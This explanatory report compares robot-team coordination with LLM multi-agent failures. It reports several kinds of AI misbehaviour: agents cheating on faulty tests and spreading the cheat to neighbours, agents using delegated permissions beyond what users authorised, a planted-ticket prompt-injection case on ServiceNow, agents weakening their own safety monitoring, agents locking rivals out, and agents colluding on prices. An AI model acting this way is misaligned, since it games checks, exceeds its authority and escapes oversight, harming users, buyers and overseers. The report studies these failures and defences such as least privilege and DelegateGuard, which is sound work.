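Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

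Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled where the first cheater was but not which agents had cheating neighbours later. The spread also depended on the problem, as all 3,055 agents in networks that worked on a second problem followed the rule. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

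Honest robots never became dishonest through contact with Byzantine teammates, so a limit such as four bad members in a team of 12 could hold for a whole job. But if one of 12 agents cheats, the system accepts the cheat, and the other 11 see it, about 11 of the 12 would end up cheating at the rate Vaid measured. Expelling the first cheater, as Zakir and colleagues' robots could do, would not help if its code stayed in the record.

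### When a group chooses what its members don't prefer

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which no agent cheats or lies. It uses "misalignment" to mean a gap between a group's choice and its members' own preferences, not a conflict with human values.

The agents played a naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The rules rewarded agreement only within a pair, but almost every group eventually settled on a single word.

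Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words, with every agent in a group running the same model. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, they first measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories. The simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups that ran the models directly.

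With an empty memory, GPT-4o was about equally likely to choose "White" or "African". Groups of GPT-4o agents were not neutral:

| Agents in group | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches can decide a small group's outcome by chance, but in a large group chance largely cancels out, and slight tendencies in how the model responds to its memory decide the outcome. These tendencies can reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The size at which a group's choice became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

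Robot research partly predicts this, since Kuckling and colleagues also found that behaviour can change sharply with team size. But their robot teams became less predictable as they approached the point of jamming, while Flint and colleagues' groups became more predictable as they grew. A jam is also easy to detect because output drops, whereas a group that has agreed on something its members didn't prefer may appear to be working perfectly.

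Groups of agents can also go wrong on decisions more practical than a word game. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one member favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models between 17% and 36%. A robot team that votes on the colour of a floor can make a similar mistake if most of its members have seen the same unrepresentative patch.

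### Getting a better-equipped agent to do it

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority. The term predates language models. In the original example, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder that also held a billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler's own permission let it overwrite the file.

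Agents that delegate to one another can fail in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. The orchestrator reads a message that contains a request for a payment.
2. It passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading.
3. The finance agent uses a valid credential to make the payment.
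4. The payment service checks the credential but can't tell that the request came from the message and not from the user.

Suppose the orchestrator needed the finance agent for a legitimate reason, to check which invoices the company had already paid. The permissions might then look like this:

| | Read the inbox | Look up past payments | Make payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user authorised | Yes | Yes | No |
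| What the orchestrator can do | Yes | No | No |
| What the finance agent can do | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the two can do together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent exceeds its own permissions, and every password check works. The problem is that the team can do anything any of its members can do. An operator who adds an agent for one ability also gives the team all of that agent's other abilities.

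AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this with agents on ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to manage support tickets. A user with few permissions wrote instructions into a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent recruited a better-equipped agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. Default settings allowed the agents to find and recruit each other.

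ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello as saying "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising the risk. MIT's AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

In a similar test of a household system, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), an untrusted search agent got a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock to act on its behalf. An agent can also misjudge its authority when no teammate is involved. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

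In robot teams, the purpose of task allocation is usually to pass a task to a better-equipped teammate. If a robot without a laser gets one with a laser to map a room, the team has succeeded. Designers of robot auctions such as MURDOCH never had to ask whether the robot requesting the work had a right to the result. The robot literature therefore has no counterpart for the failure in which an agent uses a teammate's permissions to get a result it has no right to. Assigning each task to the most capable member can make this failure more likely among agents.

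### Permissions that end with the task

The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its current task requires. A task-limited credential does this by working only for certain actions and expiring when the task ends. In the invoice example, the finance agent would receive a credential for looking up past payments. If it tried to make a payment, the service would refuse, whatever the orchestrator had asked for.

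*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) suggests a simpler rule, that an agent should act with its user's permissions instead of its own. That would stop an ordinary employee from getting everyone's salaries through an agent with access to the personnel database. But it would not have prevented the failure in the ServiceNow test, where the agents already acted with their user's permissions, because that user was an administrator and the instructions came from someone else. An agent's permissions therefore have to depend on the task as well as the user.

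Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a system that enforces such limits. Every grant of authority lists:

- who holds it and for what purpose;
- which kinds of data the holder may use;
- which operations it may carry out;
- where it may send the results;
- how many more times agents may delegate the authority.

When an agent delegates a task, it can pass on only narrower permissions than its own. For example, an orchestrator summarising a confidential contract may send text to the user or to an internal system. It asks a second agent to format the summary and permits that agent to send text only to the user. If a clause hidden in the contract tells the formatting agent to send the text to an outside address, the system blocks it. Software outside the language model checks the permission, so the text is blocked even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

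Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 45 cases with planted instructions. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, and the system blocked all of these actions. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks. The system checks where data goes but not what a message contains, so if a task legitimately involves posting to a page that outsiders can read, an agent can still post something confidential there. It also can't correct initial permissions that were too broad.

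Cancelling a grant in DelegateGuard cancels every grant that derives from it. This addresses what Reid and colleagues call unauthorised sub-agent instances, in which agents keep working after someone has shut down the orchestrator that started them. In robotics, the same persistence is usually an advantage. Dias and colleagues' robots, for example, finished their work even when no messages arrived. But MURDOCH's renewable contracts are a helpful precedent, and an operator can make an agent's credentials renewable in the same way.

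### Agents that lock each other out

Broad permissions can also make ordinary conflicts more damaging. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. The agents shared a machine and at first had no information about each other. They also had administrator rights, which let them disable accounts and stop other programs. Anthropic designed the test after observing similar behaviour in real use.

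The agents quickly interpreted each other's changes as sabotage and began to retaliate. Some shut down their rivals' programs, disguised their own, or locked the others out of the machine. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then restored their access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

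Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor also have incompatible goals, but Vaughan and colleagues' contests can settle the conflict, partly because neither robot can switch off the other. A priority rule might help agents too, but an agent with administrator rights can override it. Rewriting a program doesn't require the right to disable other accounts, so least privilege, which gives each agent only the permissions its task needs, would have prevented some of the worst tactics without resolving the underlying conflict.

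### Harm that the utility doesn't include

Even a perfect allocation method can choose a dangerous agent if the utility calculation leaves out the danger. Suppose two agents could each update a customer database with a quality of 10. Agent A can edit only the relevant records and has a cost of 4. Agent B has full access, works faster and has a cost of 2. Utility is quality minus cost, which gives 6 for A and 8 for B, so both the Hungarian method and an auction with honest bids would choose B.

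Now suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. A's limited access caps the damage at 50, while B could do damage worth 1,000. The expected harm is 0.5 for A and 10 for B. Subtracting this harm reduces A's utility to 5.5 and B's to −2, so A should get the task. The allocation method worked correctly, but the utility it maximised left out expected harm.

Some allocation systems account for risk. The cost model that Bhatt and colleagues use for outsourcing tasks includes the risk of relying on another agent, as well as that agent's price and speed. They also describe Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, which charge each winner for the losses it causes other participants. But customers and people whose data might leak don't take part in the auction, so their losses don't affect the price.

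In one such case from Anthropic's tests, groups of three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices through a public listing. The agents did well by their own measure, profit, which did not count the losses they caused buyers.

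Adding expected harm to the utility is difficult because someone has to estimate the chance of a rare event, and an error in that estimate can change the result. If B's chance of a serious mistake were 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected harm would be 1 and its utility 7, and it would win again. Agents that misjudge their chance of success on ordinary tasks are unlikely to estimate the chance of a rare disaster reliably.

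A more robust approach could build on Gerkey and Matarić's formula, which assigns a utility of zero to a robot that can't do a task. A planner could also assign zero to an agent that isn't authorised to do a task, and the usual methods would then never select that agent, however fast or cheap it was. This requires a clear rule about which agents may do which tasks, but no estimate of how likely harm is.

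However, the rule can't cover each agent separately. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to email outsiders. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. As with the two robots behind a narrow door, a planner that scores each agent and task separately would miss this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) recommends making the authority behind every handover traceable to a human's permission. The second agent's email system could then check whether anyone had authorised sending those particular records, not just whether the agent was allowed to send email.
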